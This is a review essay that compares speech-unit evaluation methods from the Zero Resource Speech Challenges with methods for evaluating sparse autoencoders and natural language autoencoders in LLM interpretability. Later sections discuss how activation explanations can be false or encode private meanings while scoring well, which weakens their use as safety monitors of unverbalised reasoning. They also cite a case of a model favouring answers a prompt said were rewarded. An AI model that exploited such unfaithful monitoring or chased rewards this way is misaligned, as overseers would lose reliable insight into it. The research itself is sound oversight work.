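Within each system, a higher free-context error goes with a lower MAP, but this pattern does not hold between systems. CPC has a slightly lower free-context error than HuBERT, yet its MAP is 15 points lower. Even the blurred HuBERT, with twice CPC's free-context error, has a MAP 10 points higher than unblurred CPC. The free-context error is therefore a poor predictor of which of two systems represents words better.

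The link within systems is also weaker evidence than it looks. Blurring raised HuBERT's fixed-context error by half, so it damaged more than context-invariance. Averaging over a whole word also undoes most of the blur, because frames well inside the word count as much as before, while a few frames from neighbouring words enter the average. For a word of 15 frames and a blur of 7, those neighbouring frames make up about 11% of the average. The fall in MAP therefore mostly reflects interference from neighbouring words, which is not quite what the phoneme test measures.

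### Where the context goes

*Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that HuBERT is more like the system with a separate number for the vowel than the one with a separate code for each context. Choi and colleagues took the middle frame of each phoneme and subtracted the average for unvoiced consonants (such as "p") from the average for voiced ones (such as "b"), which gave a direction for "this sound is voiced". They then sorted the same frames by the previous sound to get a direction for "the previous sound was voiced". They did this for eight such properties and found that directions for different positions were nearly perpendicular in HuBERT, WavLM and a third model, wav2vec 2.0. A single frame therefore carries information about its neighbours, but this is largely separate from the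 information about the current sound. Choi and colleagues didn't run an ABX test, so it is plausible but untested that these extra directions cause the free-context errors.

The picture changes once someone turns the vectors into discrete units. Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2024), in *Improving Spoken Language Modeling with Phoneme Classification*, sorted HuBERT's vectors into 500 clusters and scored them in two ways, averaging over both speaker conditions and both kinds of recording:

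| HuBERT, ABX error (%) | Context fixed | Context free |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 2.98 | 9.04 |
| Each vector replaced by the centre of its cluster | 3.84 | 7.34 |
| Each vector replaced by its cluster number | 12.23 | 30.00 |

The second and third rows use the same clusters, but one represents each cluster by its centre and the other by its number. Centres can be close together or far apart, while any two cluster numbers are equally different. Poli and colleagues conclude that several clusters represent the same phoneme in different contexts. The centres of these clusters lie close together, so splitting the phoneme has little effect on the score unless the scorer treats the clusters as unrelated labels.

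The same paper shows that this can happen even with nearly context-invariant vectors. The researchers trained HuBERT further on 100 hours of labelled speech to predict the phoneme in each frame, and its free-context error fell to 1.87%. But when they sorted the new vectors into 500 clusters, the cluster numbers had a free-context error of 26.88%. There are about 40 phonemes, so each has about a dozen clusters on average, and two examples of the same vowel often land in different clusters. Using the predicted phoneme as the code instead gave an error of 5.40%.

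### Have later models closed the gap?

The published scores suggest that models cope well with changes in the surrounding sounds only with the help of phoneme labels. Training a model to ignore noise or speakers makes a modest difference. In the 2024 comparison, WavLM's error rose from 2.54% to 8.26% when the surrounding sounds were allowed to vary. The error of ContentVec, a model designed to discard speaker information, rose from 2.54% to 6.89%.

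Ortiz Tandazo, Khentout and colleagues (2025), in *MAUBERT*, trained HuBERT further on phonetic labels from 55 languages and then tested it on five others: Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian. The figures are for a single speaker:

| ABX error (%) | Context fixed | Context free |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 3.77 | 8.55 |
| XEUS | 3.58 | 9.28 |
| MAUBERT (phone version) | 2.96 | 5.49 |
| The same, after 10 hours of unlabelled speech in the test language | 2.49 | 4.82 |
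| The same, after 10 hours of labelled speech in the test language | 1.79 | 2.88 |

Training MAUBERT with labels from other languages cut the gap from 4.8 points to 2.5. More audio did not have the same effect. The self-supervised model XEUS learned from a million hours of speech in over 4,000 languages, including these five, but has a wider gap than HuBERT, which learned from 960 hours of English.

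A different kind of experiment supports the same conclusion. Human listeners can assign the same sound to different categories depending on the surrounding sounds, which helps them compensate for coarticulation. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026) tested whether a speech model adjusts to surrounding tones in a similar way. It found no such adjustment in any layer after self-supervised training, but some evidence of it in the later layers after fine-tuning.

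It is still an open question how changing the surrounding sounds would affect ABX scores for SpidR, a newer self-supervised model. *SpidR* (Poli, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) lists sensitivity to context among the weaknesses of existing speech units, but its ABX scores all come from triphones with fixed neighbours. *GSLM2* (2026) reports ABX errors for the successor, SpidR 2.0, on DiscoPhon, a benchmark whose ABX test also uses triphones. Researchers use fixed context partly because the older Libri-Light scoring code hard-coded it, as Poli and colleagues noted when they introduced fastabx, which allows either fixed or varying context.

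The free-context test isn't meaningful for some newer systems. Mimi, a codec that compresses speech into tokens, produces one token every 80 milliseconds, but a phoneme lasts about 70 on average. _Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks_ (2026) points out that a token for one phoneme will therefore also contain parts of its neighbours, so no choice of test items can isolate the phoneme.

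### Latents that miss some of their own cases

SAE latents can have the same fault as the clusters. If a researcher reads the texts on which a latent fires and finds that they all mention numbers, they may call it the "number" latent. But those texts can't show which numbers the latent misses.

One possible cause is feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation. An SAE may have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the language model uses the general category.

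Speech researchers explicitly allow for this. *DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout et al., 2026) lets systems use 256 units for languages with 27 to 42 phonemes, and accepts any number of units per phoneme. In a harder version, each phoneme gets exactly one unit, and the phone error rate for one of the SpidR baselines rises from 62% to 137%. (The rate can exceed 100% because it counts extra phonemes as errors.) An SAE evaluator can't set up the harder version, because nobody knows the right number of features.

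The other cause, feature absorption, is harder to spot because a general latent does exist. For example, a "number" latent might fire on numbers but not on dates, because a "date" latent fires on those instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this, just as it encourages a single latent for two features that often occur together. If the "date" latent points halfway between the directions for "number" and "date", it can reconstruct the activation for a date on its own, which incurs a smaller penalty than having both latents fire. The "number" latent still fires on other numbers, so its examples look consistent.

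Researchers usually measure absorption using the first letter of a word, a concept whose labels are certain. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers first find the latents that best predict, say, an initial "s". They then look for words beginning with "s" where those latents don't fire and another latent supplies much of the "s" direction (at least 40% of it, for the strictest count). In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main latent fires on seven words out of ten and others cover the remaining three, so the absorption score is 30%. This works for spelling, but most latents don't correspond to anything with a ready-made list of cases.

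Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) do without the list in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collected 15 snippets of text on which it fires, each containing the firing token and the ten tokens on either side. They had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts of the same kind from these snippets, without any description of the latent. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it fires.

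They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Most of the 2,061 latents they could test did well. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) fired on half the new texts or fewer, so they missed at least half of what they seemed to represent. Of those 82, 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

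GPT-4.1-mini may have written bad examples, so Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 of the texts that failed to activate a latent with texts that did activate it, mixed in with controls. The annotators judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. The sample was small and one of the authors was an annotator, though the annotators didn't know which text was which.

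Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million, and it fell in all seven types of SAE tested. At a given size, sensitivity was higher when the SAE allowed more latents to fire at once. Absorption would be expected to produce both trends, since a larger dictionary has more specialised latents and a looser limit on how many can fire puts less pressure on the general ones to stay off. But the sensitivity score doesn't identify the cause of a miss.

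These averages leave out the latents that depend most on the surrounding text. The authors kept a latent only if it still fired on at least 90% of its own snippets after they removed the rest of the text. This excluded 51% of the latents at the smallest size and 79% at the largest. Some of the excluded latents may be good ones that track something only a longer passage reveals, such as a document's subject. The surrounding text also matters for the remaining latents. Eight of the interpretable ones never fired on the new texts, and the authors suspect that three of these failed because GPT-4.1-mini put the crucial words at the very start, with no text before them.

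### Scoring the same contrast twice

The sensitivity test has no equivalent of the fixed-context condition. The new texts differ from the old ones in topic, wording and position at once, so any of these could cause a miss. The speech design can separate them, and it is worth copying its approach of scoring one contrast with the surroundings held fixed, scoring it again with the surroundings varied, and reporting the difference between the two scores.

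Suppose a latent seems to represent plural nouns. A researcher could write pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural, with some pairs styled as news reports and others as recipes. Suppose the latent's strength is 0.9 on plurals and 0.4 on singulars in the news sentences, but 0.3 on plurals and 0 on singulars in the recipes. The plural scores higher within each style, so the fixed-context error is zero. But a singular noun in the news scores higher than a plural noun in a recipe, so no single threshold separates plurals from singulars across both styles. Varying the style, position and topic one at a time would show which of them the latent depends on.

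This requires labels for the text, which the researcher has written, but no list of the model's features. It also works better on one latent at a time than on whole activation vectors. In whole vectors, context can dominate the distances and hide a perfectly consistent feature, as with the two-number vowels. A large gap would show that the latent is not a general plural detector. It would not show whether the SAE has split a single feature or the model itself treats plurals in recipes differently.

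## Scoring a whole inventory: discovered words, bitrate and resynthesis

ABX tests one contrast at a time, and the scorer picks the contrasts. Continuous vectors can score well on it without containing any units. The word-discovery task of 2017 and the synthesis task of 2019, both reopened in 2020, required a complete set of units.

### Finding words in a stream of sound

A word-discovery system outputs fragments of audio, each with a start time, an end time and a cluster number, which is the same for all fragments that it treats as one word. The scorer reads off each fragment's phonemes from the gold transcription. If the edge of a fragment cuts through a phoneme, the phoneme counts when more than 30 milliseconds of it, or more than half, lies inside. In 2020, Dunbar and colleagues divided the task into three jobs with separate scores:

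- Matching means deciding that two fragments are the same. For each matched pair, the scorer counts the fewest phonemes one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one fragment into the other, and divides by the length of the longer one. "Fed" and "led" differ in one phoneme out of three, so their distance is 33%. The average over all matched pairs is the normalised edit distance (NED). Coverage is the share of the corpus that the matched fragments take up.
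- Building a lexicon means sorting the fragments into clusters. Grouping precision is, roughly, the share of pairs within clusters that have the same phonemes, and grouping recall is the share of same-phoneme pairs that ended up in one cluster. The type scores compare the discovered forms with the list of real words, leaving out anything shorter than 3 phonemes or longer than 20.
- Segmenting means cutting the speech in the right places. The token scores count fragments that coincide exactly with a spoken word, and the boundary scores count the individual cuts.

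Precision and recall for types, tokens and boundaries work as in the same-different test, with proposed words or boundaries in place of pairs. The F-score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

Suppose the corpus is one sentence, "Ben fed Meg then Ben led Tom", spoken without pauses. It has seven words, six of them different, with six boundaries between them. Each word has three phonemes, counting "th" as one. A cautious system reports only that the two "Bens" match. A thorough system divides up the whole sentence. It also matches the two "Bens", but it places one boundary a phoneme too late, giving "Megth" and "en", and puts "fed" and "led" in the same cluster.

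| | Cautious system | Thorough system |
|---|---|---|
| NED (lower is better) | 0% | 17% |
| Coverage | 29% | 57% |
| Grouping, precision / recall | 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% |
| Type, precision / recall | 100% / 17% | 80% / 67% |
| Token, precision / recall | 100% / 29% | 71% / 71% |
| Boundary, precision / recall | 100% / 50% | 83% / 83% |

The cautious system has a perfect NED because the score covers only the pairs it reported, so leaving out doubtful cases does not worsen it. The thorough system could not skip any stretch of speech, even where the evidence was poor. It has higher coverage and higher F-scores for types, tokens and boundaries.

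The real results followed the same pattern. Systems built to cluster fragments had a low NED, while systems built to segment everything had high coverage and boundary scores. Changing one setting can move a system along this trade-off. For Mandarin, the organisers raised their baseline's matching threshold from 0.88 to 0.90 to bring its NED close to that in other languages. In 2020, a team from Tampere entered two versions of one method, one favouring coverage and the other match quality, and both achieved a better trade-off than the 2017 systems.

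When a study shows the twenty clearest latents from a dictionary of a million, readers learn that some latents are clean, but not how much of the network's activity those latents account for. Reporting NED without coverage leaves the same gap. The type, token and boundary scores would be harder to apply to SAEs because they need a list of the real words.

### The same sentence in another voice

In the synthesis task, an encoder turned a recording into codes, and a synthesiser turned the codes back into speech in a different person's voice. The codes did not have to match any list of phonemes. Because the voice had to change, a system could not simply store the audio and play it back. For Indonesian, teams had 15 hours of speech from many people for discovering the units, and an hour and a half from one person for learning the target voice. The test sentences came from speakers in neither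 set.

Human listeners then typed what they heard. The scorer compared each answer with the correct text and computed a character error rate, the number of letters that would have to change divided by the text's length. Listeners also rated from 1 to 5 how natural the speech sounded and how closely it resembled the target voice. The organisers mixed in natural recordings and dropped anyone whose error rate on those was 80% or more, which left 68 listeners for Indonesian and 35 for English.

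Scoring resynthesised speech tests the units in their intended use, but the score also depends on the synthesiser. Listeners understood the output better in 2020 than in 2019, even when the units were no better by ABX, because teams had built better synthesisers. One team used the transitions between consonants and vowels as units instead of phonemes, and its two systems sounded particularly natural. Dunbar and colleagues attributed this to the waveform generator, but whatever the cause, speech can sound natural without phoneme-like units.

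### Counting the bits

Without a limit on the code, an encoder could pass on nearly all the acoustic detail and leave the synthesiser to sort it out. The challenge therefore also measured the bitrate, the amount of information the code carries per second. For a sequence of $n$ symbols lasting $D$ seconds, in which symbol $s$ makes up a share $p(s)$ of the sequence, it is

$$B = \frac{n}{D}\,H, \qquad H = -\sum_{s} p(s) \log_2 p(s)$$

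The sum runs over the distinct symbols, and $H$ is the entropy, the average number of bits needed per symbol. (The formula printed in the 2020 paper leaves out the minus sign and sums over every position in the sequence, which would count common symbols many times over.)

Suppose a system turns two seconds of speech into 16 symbols: A eight times, B four times, and C and D twice each. Their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits per symbol. At eight symbols per second, the bitrate is 14 bits per second. If all four symbols were equally common, the bitrate would be 16 bits per second.

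The formula ignores the order of the symbols. Writing each one twice in a row would double the bitrate to 28 without adding information, so a high bitrate can reflect repetition as well as detail. Feng, Lee and Peng (2019), in *Combining Adversarial Training and Disentangled Speech Representation for Robust Zero-Resource Subword Modeling*, merged consecutive repeats before scoring their units. Bitrate is also not very informative for continuous vectors, because the software treats every distinct vector as a separate symbol. Two of Feng and colleagues' continuous representations had the same bitrate of 1,733 on English, probably because nearly every vector was unique and the bitrate depended only on the number of vectors.

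A low bitrate is easy to reach, since a system that always outputs the same code has a bitrate of zero. Its ABX error would be 50%, so the two scores have to be read together. These are the results for Indonesian that Feng and colleagues report. The baseline found its units without labels, and the topline was a recogniser trained on transcriptions:

| | ABX error (%) | Bitrate (bits/s) | Character error (%) | Naturalness (1–5) |
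|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.46 | 74.55 | 62 | 2.07 |
| Topline | 16.09 | 35.20 | 28 | 3.92 |
| Feng and colleagues | 10.64 | 470.2 | 74 | 1.28 |
| The same, smoothed | 16.87 | 299.2 | 66 | 1.67 |

Feng and colleagues' units have a much lower ABX error than the topline. But listeners got 74% of the characters wrong in speech synthesised from them, more than with the baseline, whose ABX error is over twice as high. Smoothing removed some of the labels that lasted only a single frame, which raised the ABX error but made the speech easier to understand. Those brief labels probably carried acoustic detail that helped to tell triphones apart but also gave the synthesiser an erratic sequence.

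The 2020 systems lowered the ABX error achievable at a given bitrate, but few came near the bitrate of a phoneme transcription. Dunbar and colleagues concluded that the best discrete codes were still about ten times as detailed as phonemes. The topline had the lowest bitrate in the table and by far the most intelligible speech, so a compact, high-quality code does exist. The extra detail in the other codes could be traces of the speaker's voice, separate codes for one phoneme in different contexts, or plain repetition, but the bitrate doesn't distinguish among these.

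### Few latents and a small error

SAEs involve a similar trade-off. Researchers usually measure how much an SAE preserves by its reconstruction error, and how compact its code is by L0, the average number of latents active at once. They train several SAEs with different sparsity settings and plot reconstruction error against L0. A design with a lower curve than another reconstructs activations more accurately with the same number of active latents.

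L0 is cruder than bitrate because it ignores the size of the dictionary. If 20 latents are on, L0 is 20 for any dictionary, but specifying which 20 takes up to 259 bits with a dictionary of 65,536 latents and up to 339 bits with one of about a million, not counting the bits needed to record how strongly each is on. Part of the advantage of a larger dictionary may therefore come from its code carrying more information.

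Reconstruction error, for its part, ignores what the later layers need. The usual remedy is to splice the rebuilt activation into the model. A researcher runs the model on some text up to the layer in question, replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with the SAE's output $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and lets the remaining layers run as normal. If the SAE has lost something the model needs, its predictions of the next token get worse. Researchers often express the result as a share of the damage that removing the layer's activations altogether would do:

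$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's prediction loss, where lower is better. If the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the spliced activations and 8.0 with all of them set to zero, the SAE recovers 4.8 of 5.0, or 96%. The percentage depends heavily on the loss with zeroed activations. If that loss were only 4.0, the same SAE would recover 0.8 of 1.0, or 80%, although it would still raise the normal loss by 0.2.

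Splicing still doesn't show whether the latents are the right ones. The dictionary discussed earlier has an extra latent halfway between two features that are often on together. It rebuilds the activation as exactly as a dictionary with only the two separate latents, so both recover 100% of the loss. The dictionary with the extra latent even scores better on L0, because it uses one latent where the other uses two.

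The later layers receive only the sum of the parts, and many different sets of parts can have the same sum. Successful reconstruction therefore shows that the code preserved the information, but does not show how the code divided it into units. The speech task was stricter than the SAE test in one respect, because the output had to be in a new voice, so copying the input would fail. An SAE has to reproduce its input, and only the limit on active latents prevents it from copying.

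### From activations to English and back

After training an SAE, someone still has to work out what each latent means. A newer kind of tool uses English as the code instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such tools at the AI company Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser takes in an activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs a vector. Training rewards the verbaliser when this vector is close to the original activation. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

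$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is its reconstruction, $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many examples. A reconstructor that always output the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated on three of Anthropic's Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

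They point out that this objective doesn't require the description to be readable, let alone true. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up. To prevent this, they first trained both copies on Claude-written summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

The descriptions can be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and its descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses. But the descriptions contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

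Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break networks down completely into understandable parts and towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason is a concern that models will do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so reading their outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and evaluate monitoring methods that inspect activations directly.

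### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested whether accurate reconstruction requires accurate text. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's normal summaries. For the other, they told Claude to write false statements related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century.

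| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reconstruction training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before it | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two tools ended up reconstructing activations almost equally well, but the normal one produced about ten times as many plausible claims. Training on reconstruction also made the normal tool's descriptions less plausible than they were at the start.

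It does remove text that carries no information. When Zhang and Turner had every description end with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. The false statements survived because they varied with the input, so the reconstructor could learn what each kind of falsehood indicated. They also contained some truth, since Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose training descriptions covered only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67, so those few correct words may account for much of the score.

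Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one claim at a time and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. Of 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for the same Qwen model, only about 2% made a detectable difference. The true share is probably higher because the test is not very sensitive. A similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the description did little harm, while masking its content words ruined the reconstruction. The score therefore seems to depend mainly on the general subject, which a description can get right even when its specifics are wrong.

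Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how much of the information a reader could use. They gave a language model only the description and asked it to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. With the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, it was right 97% to 99% of the time. Yet the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions. (A claim about the model's plans could lack support in the text and still be true of the activation, but this can't excuse invented names and quotations.)

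Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs on three open models. An index combining unsupported claims and bad writing rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Both changed over the same training, so the correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes more false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Training on reconstruction did not make normally trained descriptions more truthful in any of these studies.

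### Swapping the words

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean. Imagine swapping "dog" and "cat" in everything the verbaliser writes, and having the reconstructor swap them back before it reads the text. If $V$ is the verbaliser, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ the swap, then

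$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

Every activation is reconstructed exactly as before, so the FVE is unchanged, but a person reading the text would think the model was processing something about cats when it was processing something about dogs. The same is true of any consistent exchange of texts.

Exchanging codes 17 and 52 throughout a speech code gives an equally good code, because the numbers had no meaning beforehand. Exchanging English words in the same way can do harm, because people read them with their ordinary meanings.

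The proof doesn't show how often training leads to such private meanings. Dingeto found them in all five standard runs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of each activation was known exactly. In those runs, the reconstructor relied on false wording that a separately trained reconstructor mostly could not use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of private meanings in the Claude tools, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. The false claims in those descriptions are therefore unlikely to be mainly a private code.

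### True descriptions against near misses

Denamganaï also tested whether a reader can tell true from false with the help of an NLA. Like ABX, the test uses near misses. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account, then changed one or two details to make false ones, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark". A reader had to rank the true account above the false ones. The score is scaled so that 0% is the reader's performance with evidence from an unrelated conversation and 100% is a perfect ranking.

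When the wrong answers were accounts of other conversations, readers using the Qwen NLA scored 58% to 74%. When the wrong answers were near misses, a language model reading the descriptions scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, a small Google model. The same language model scored 92% to 100% when it could read the conversation itself, so the questions were answerable. The descriptions identify the conversation well enough but lose most of the details needed to tell a true account from a close false one.

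Anyone can check the details of a conversation by reading it, so NLAs would be more valuable for revealing facts about the model's own processing. Denamganaï tested them on whether a hint in a multiple-choice question had caused the model's answer, which was determined by running the model again without the hint. A probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

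Reconstruction training can leave true information like this unrewarded. In an example from Lek and colleagues, four equally likely activations of length 1 point right, left, up and down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the reconstructor must still output a single vector of length 1. If it guesses "right", the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without any description, the errors for the same guess are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the description earns no reward.

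Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction only tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation. They think that testing whether it correctly describes what the activation does requires changing the network and observing the effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such experiments. In one, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector.

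They took this as evidence that the description had captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think it supports a weaker conclusion. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model might respond much as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers are penalised. That would happen whether the original activation held a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. The experiment shows that this part of the activation affects the output, which a reconstruction score alone can't show.

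## Real words against invented ones: the minimal-pair tests of 2021

In the synthesis task, listeners judged discovered units by whether they could understand speech rebuilt from them. In 2021 the organisers asked whether a machine could learn a language from such units. Teams turned audiobooks into sequences of units and trained a language model to predict them. The organisers then tested whether the model had learned any English words, grammar or meanings.

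Nguyen and colleagues tested models on pairs of recordings, one of a real word such as "brick" and one of an invented word such as "blick". A model gets a pair right, whatever units it uses, if it gives the real word a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Researchers usually grade a language model by how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for discovered units, because the score depends on how fine-grained the units are, and every system has its own.

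### Words, sentences and meanings

The word test, sWUGGY, uses synthetic voices to read out the real and invented words. The scorer turns each recording into codes $q_1, \dots, q_T$ and works out how probable the model finds the sequence. This is simple for an LSTM, a network that reads the codes from left to right and predicts each one from those before it:

$$p(q_1,\dots,q_T) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(q_i \mid q_1,\dots,q_{i-1})$$

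If "brick" were encoded as three codes with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, its score would be their product, 0.04. If "blick" had the same probabilities except for 0.1 on the middle code, it would score 0.02 and the model would get the pair right.

BERT, a larger network, learns by filling in hidden stretches of codes, so it doesn't give a left-to-right probability. Instead, the scorer hides 15 codes in a row, records the probability BERT assigns them, moves forward five codes and repeats, then multiplies the results. This counts most codes about three times, but the test only uses which item in each pair scores higher. The settings still affect accuracy. One BERT model got 59% of the pairs right with windows of five codes that didn't overlap, and 73% with windows of 15 that moved one code at a time. The test result therefore depends on both the model and the method used to get probabilities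 from it.

The invented words need careful selection. If real words tended to contain commoner sounds, a model could pass by learning which sounds are common, without learning any words. A program called Wuggy proposed several invented words for each real one, with similar syllables. Nguyen and colleagues then calculated how common the single phonemes and the pairs of neighbouring phonemes in each word were. For each such measure $m$, let $\mathrm{acc}_m$ be the share of pairs in which the real word has the higher value. They chose invented words that kept this sum close to zero:

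$$\sum_m \big|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - 0.5\,\big|$$

The sounds in one member of a pair can be more common than those in the other, as long as the differences balance out across pairs. If "brick" has more common sounds than its partner, another pair can have the reverse, so choosing the item with more common sounds succeeds about half the time. When the team balanced all the words together, short and frequent words still had an advantage, so they balanced each group of similar length and frequency separately. They did not control for longer sequences, so a model might still benefit from knowing which runs of three sounds are common.

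The grammar test, sBLIMP, works the same way with 63,000 pairs of sentences, such as "dogs eat meat" and "dogs eats meat". It is a spoken version of BLiMP, a written test.

The meaning test, sSIMI, uses distances instead of probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated "abduct" and "kidnap" 8.63 for similarity, and "abduct" and "tap" 0.5. The scorer condenses the model's activations for each word into one vector and measures how similar the vectors in each pair are. The score is the rank correlation between these similarities and the human ratings, multiplied by 100, so 0 means no relationship and 100 means the same order. The test has two parts, one with synthetic voices and one with words cut from audiobooks.

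### The results

The baselines below were trained on the 50 CPC codes described earlier, and the toplines in the last three rows were trained on transcriptions or text. The figures come from van Niekerk, Nortje and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing*. Their own challenge entry is listed as system BN.

| | sWUGGY (%) | sBLIMP (%) | sSIMI, synthetic | sSIMI, natural |
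|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM baseline | 61 | 53 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| System BN (LSTM) | 65 | 54 | 9.2 | −1.1 |
| BERT baseline | 68 | 56 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| BERT on a phoneme label for every frame | 92 | 63 | 8.5 | 2.4 |
| BERT on phonemes, each written once | 98 | 67 | 12.2 | 20.2 |
| RoBERTa, a larger BERT trained on text | 96 | 82 | 33.2 | 27.8 |

The 30-point gap on sWUGGY between the BERT baseline and BERT on phonemes is probably too large, because the baseline's 68% seems to cover both familiar and unfamiliar words, while the toplines' scores match those for familiar words alone. Nguyen and colleagues had reported 75.5% for the same baseline on 20,000 pairs whose real words all occur in the training recordings. They also prepared 20,000 pairs whose real words don't occur there, and van Niekerk and colleagues describe a test set of 40,000 pairs. On familiar words the gap is about 22 points. If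 the 68% does cover both sets, the baseline scored about 60% on the unfamiliar words, perhaps because they share stems or endings with words in the recordings.

The BERT baseline's grammar score is barely above that of a much simpler method. On the development set, which researchers use for tuning, the baseline scored 56.1%, and a method that only counts how common each word is scored 54.4%. On subject-verb agreement, as in "dogs eat", the baseline scored 51.6%. RoBERTa got 87.8% of these pairs right, and people got 90.9% right in the written version.

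### Are the units or the language model at fault?

Gold frame labels have an ABX error of zero, so training BERT on them in the same way as on the discovered codes shows how much the scores could gain from better units. On familiar words, the score rises from 75.5% to 92%, most of the way to the 98% for written phonemes. On grammar, it rises only from 56% to 63%, still 19 points behind RoBERTa. Most of the grammar deficit would therefore remain even with perfect units.

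The cause of the rest is less clear. RoBERTa learned from about 3,000 times as much text as the transcriptions contain, and its units are pieces of words. Writing each phoneme once, instead of repeating its label for as long as the sound lasts, adds four points, although that version of BERT was also trained with single symbols hidden instead of long stretches. Van Niekerk and colleagues suggest that grammar and meaning may require units more like syllables or words.

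The 63% for phoneme labels could also rise with a better language model. Nguyen, Sagot and Dupoux (2022), in *Are discrete units necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?*, trained a different implementation of BERT on the same 50 codes. The word score rose from 75.5% to 80.3%. The grammar score rose from 56.2% to 59.9%, about half the improvement that perfect labels had brought. Their scores for perfect labels are identical to those from 2020 and so probably come from the old implementation. Perfect labels might do better with the new one.

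System BN is a case of better units leading to a better language model. Its word score was 65%, against 61% for the LSTM baseline, and both systems used the same kind of LSTM. When van Niekerk and colleagues compared the two systems' codes on clean recordings, BN had the lower ABX error, at 5.38% against 6.38% within speakers and 6.56% against 8.26% across speakers. Before clustering, they had subtracted each recording's average vector, which mainly reflects who is speaking, and evened out the scale. The challenge results list a higher ABX error for BN than for the baseline because the baseline's scores came from continuous CPC vectors, while BN's came from its codes.

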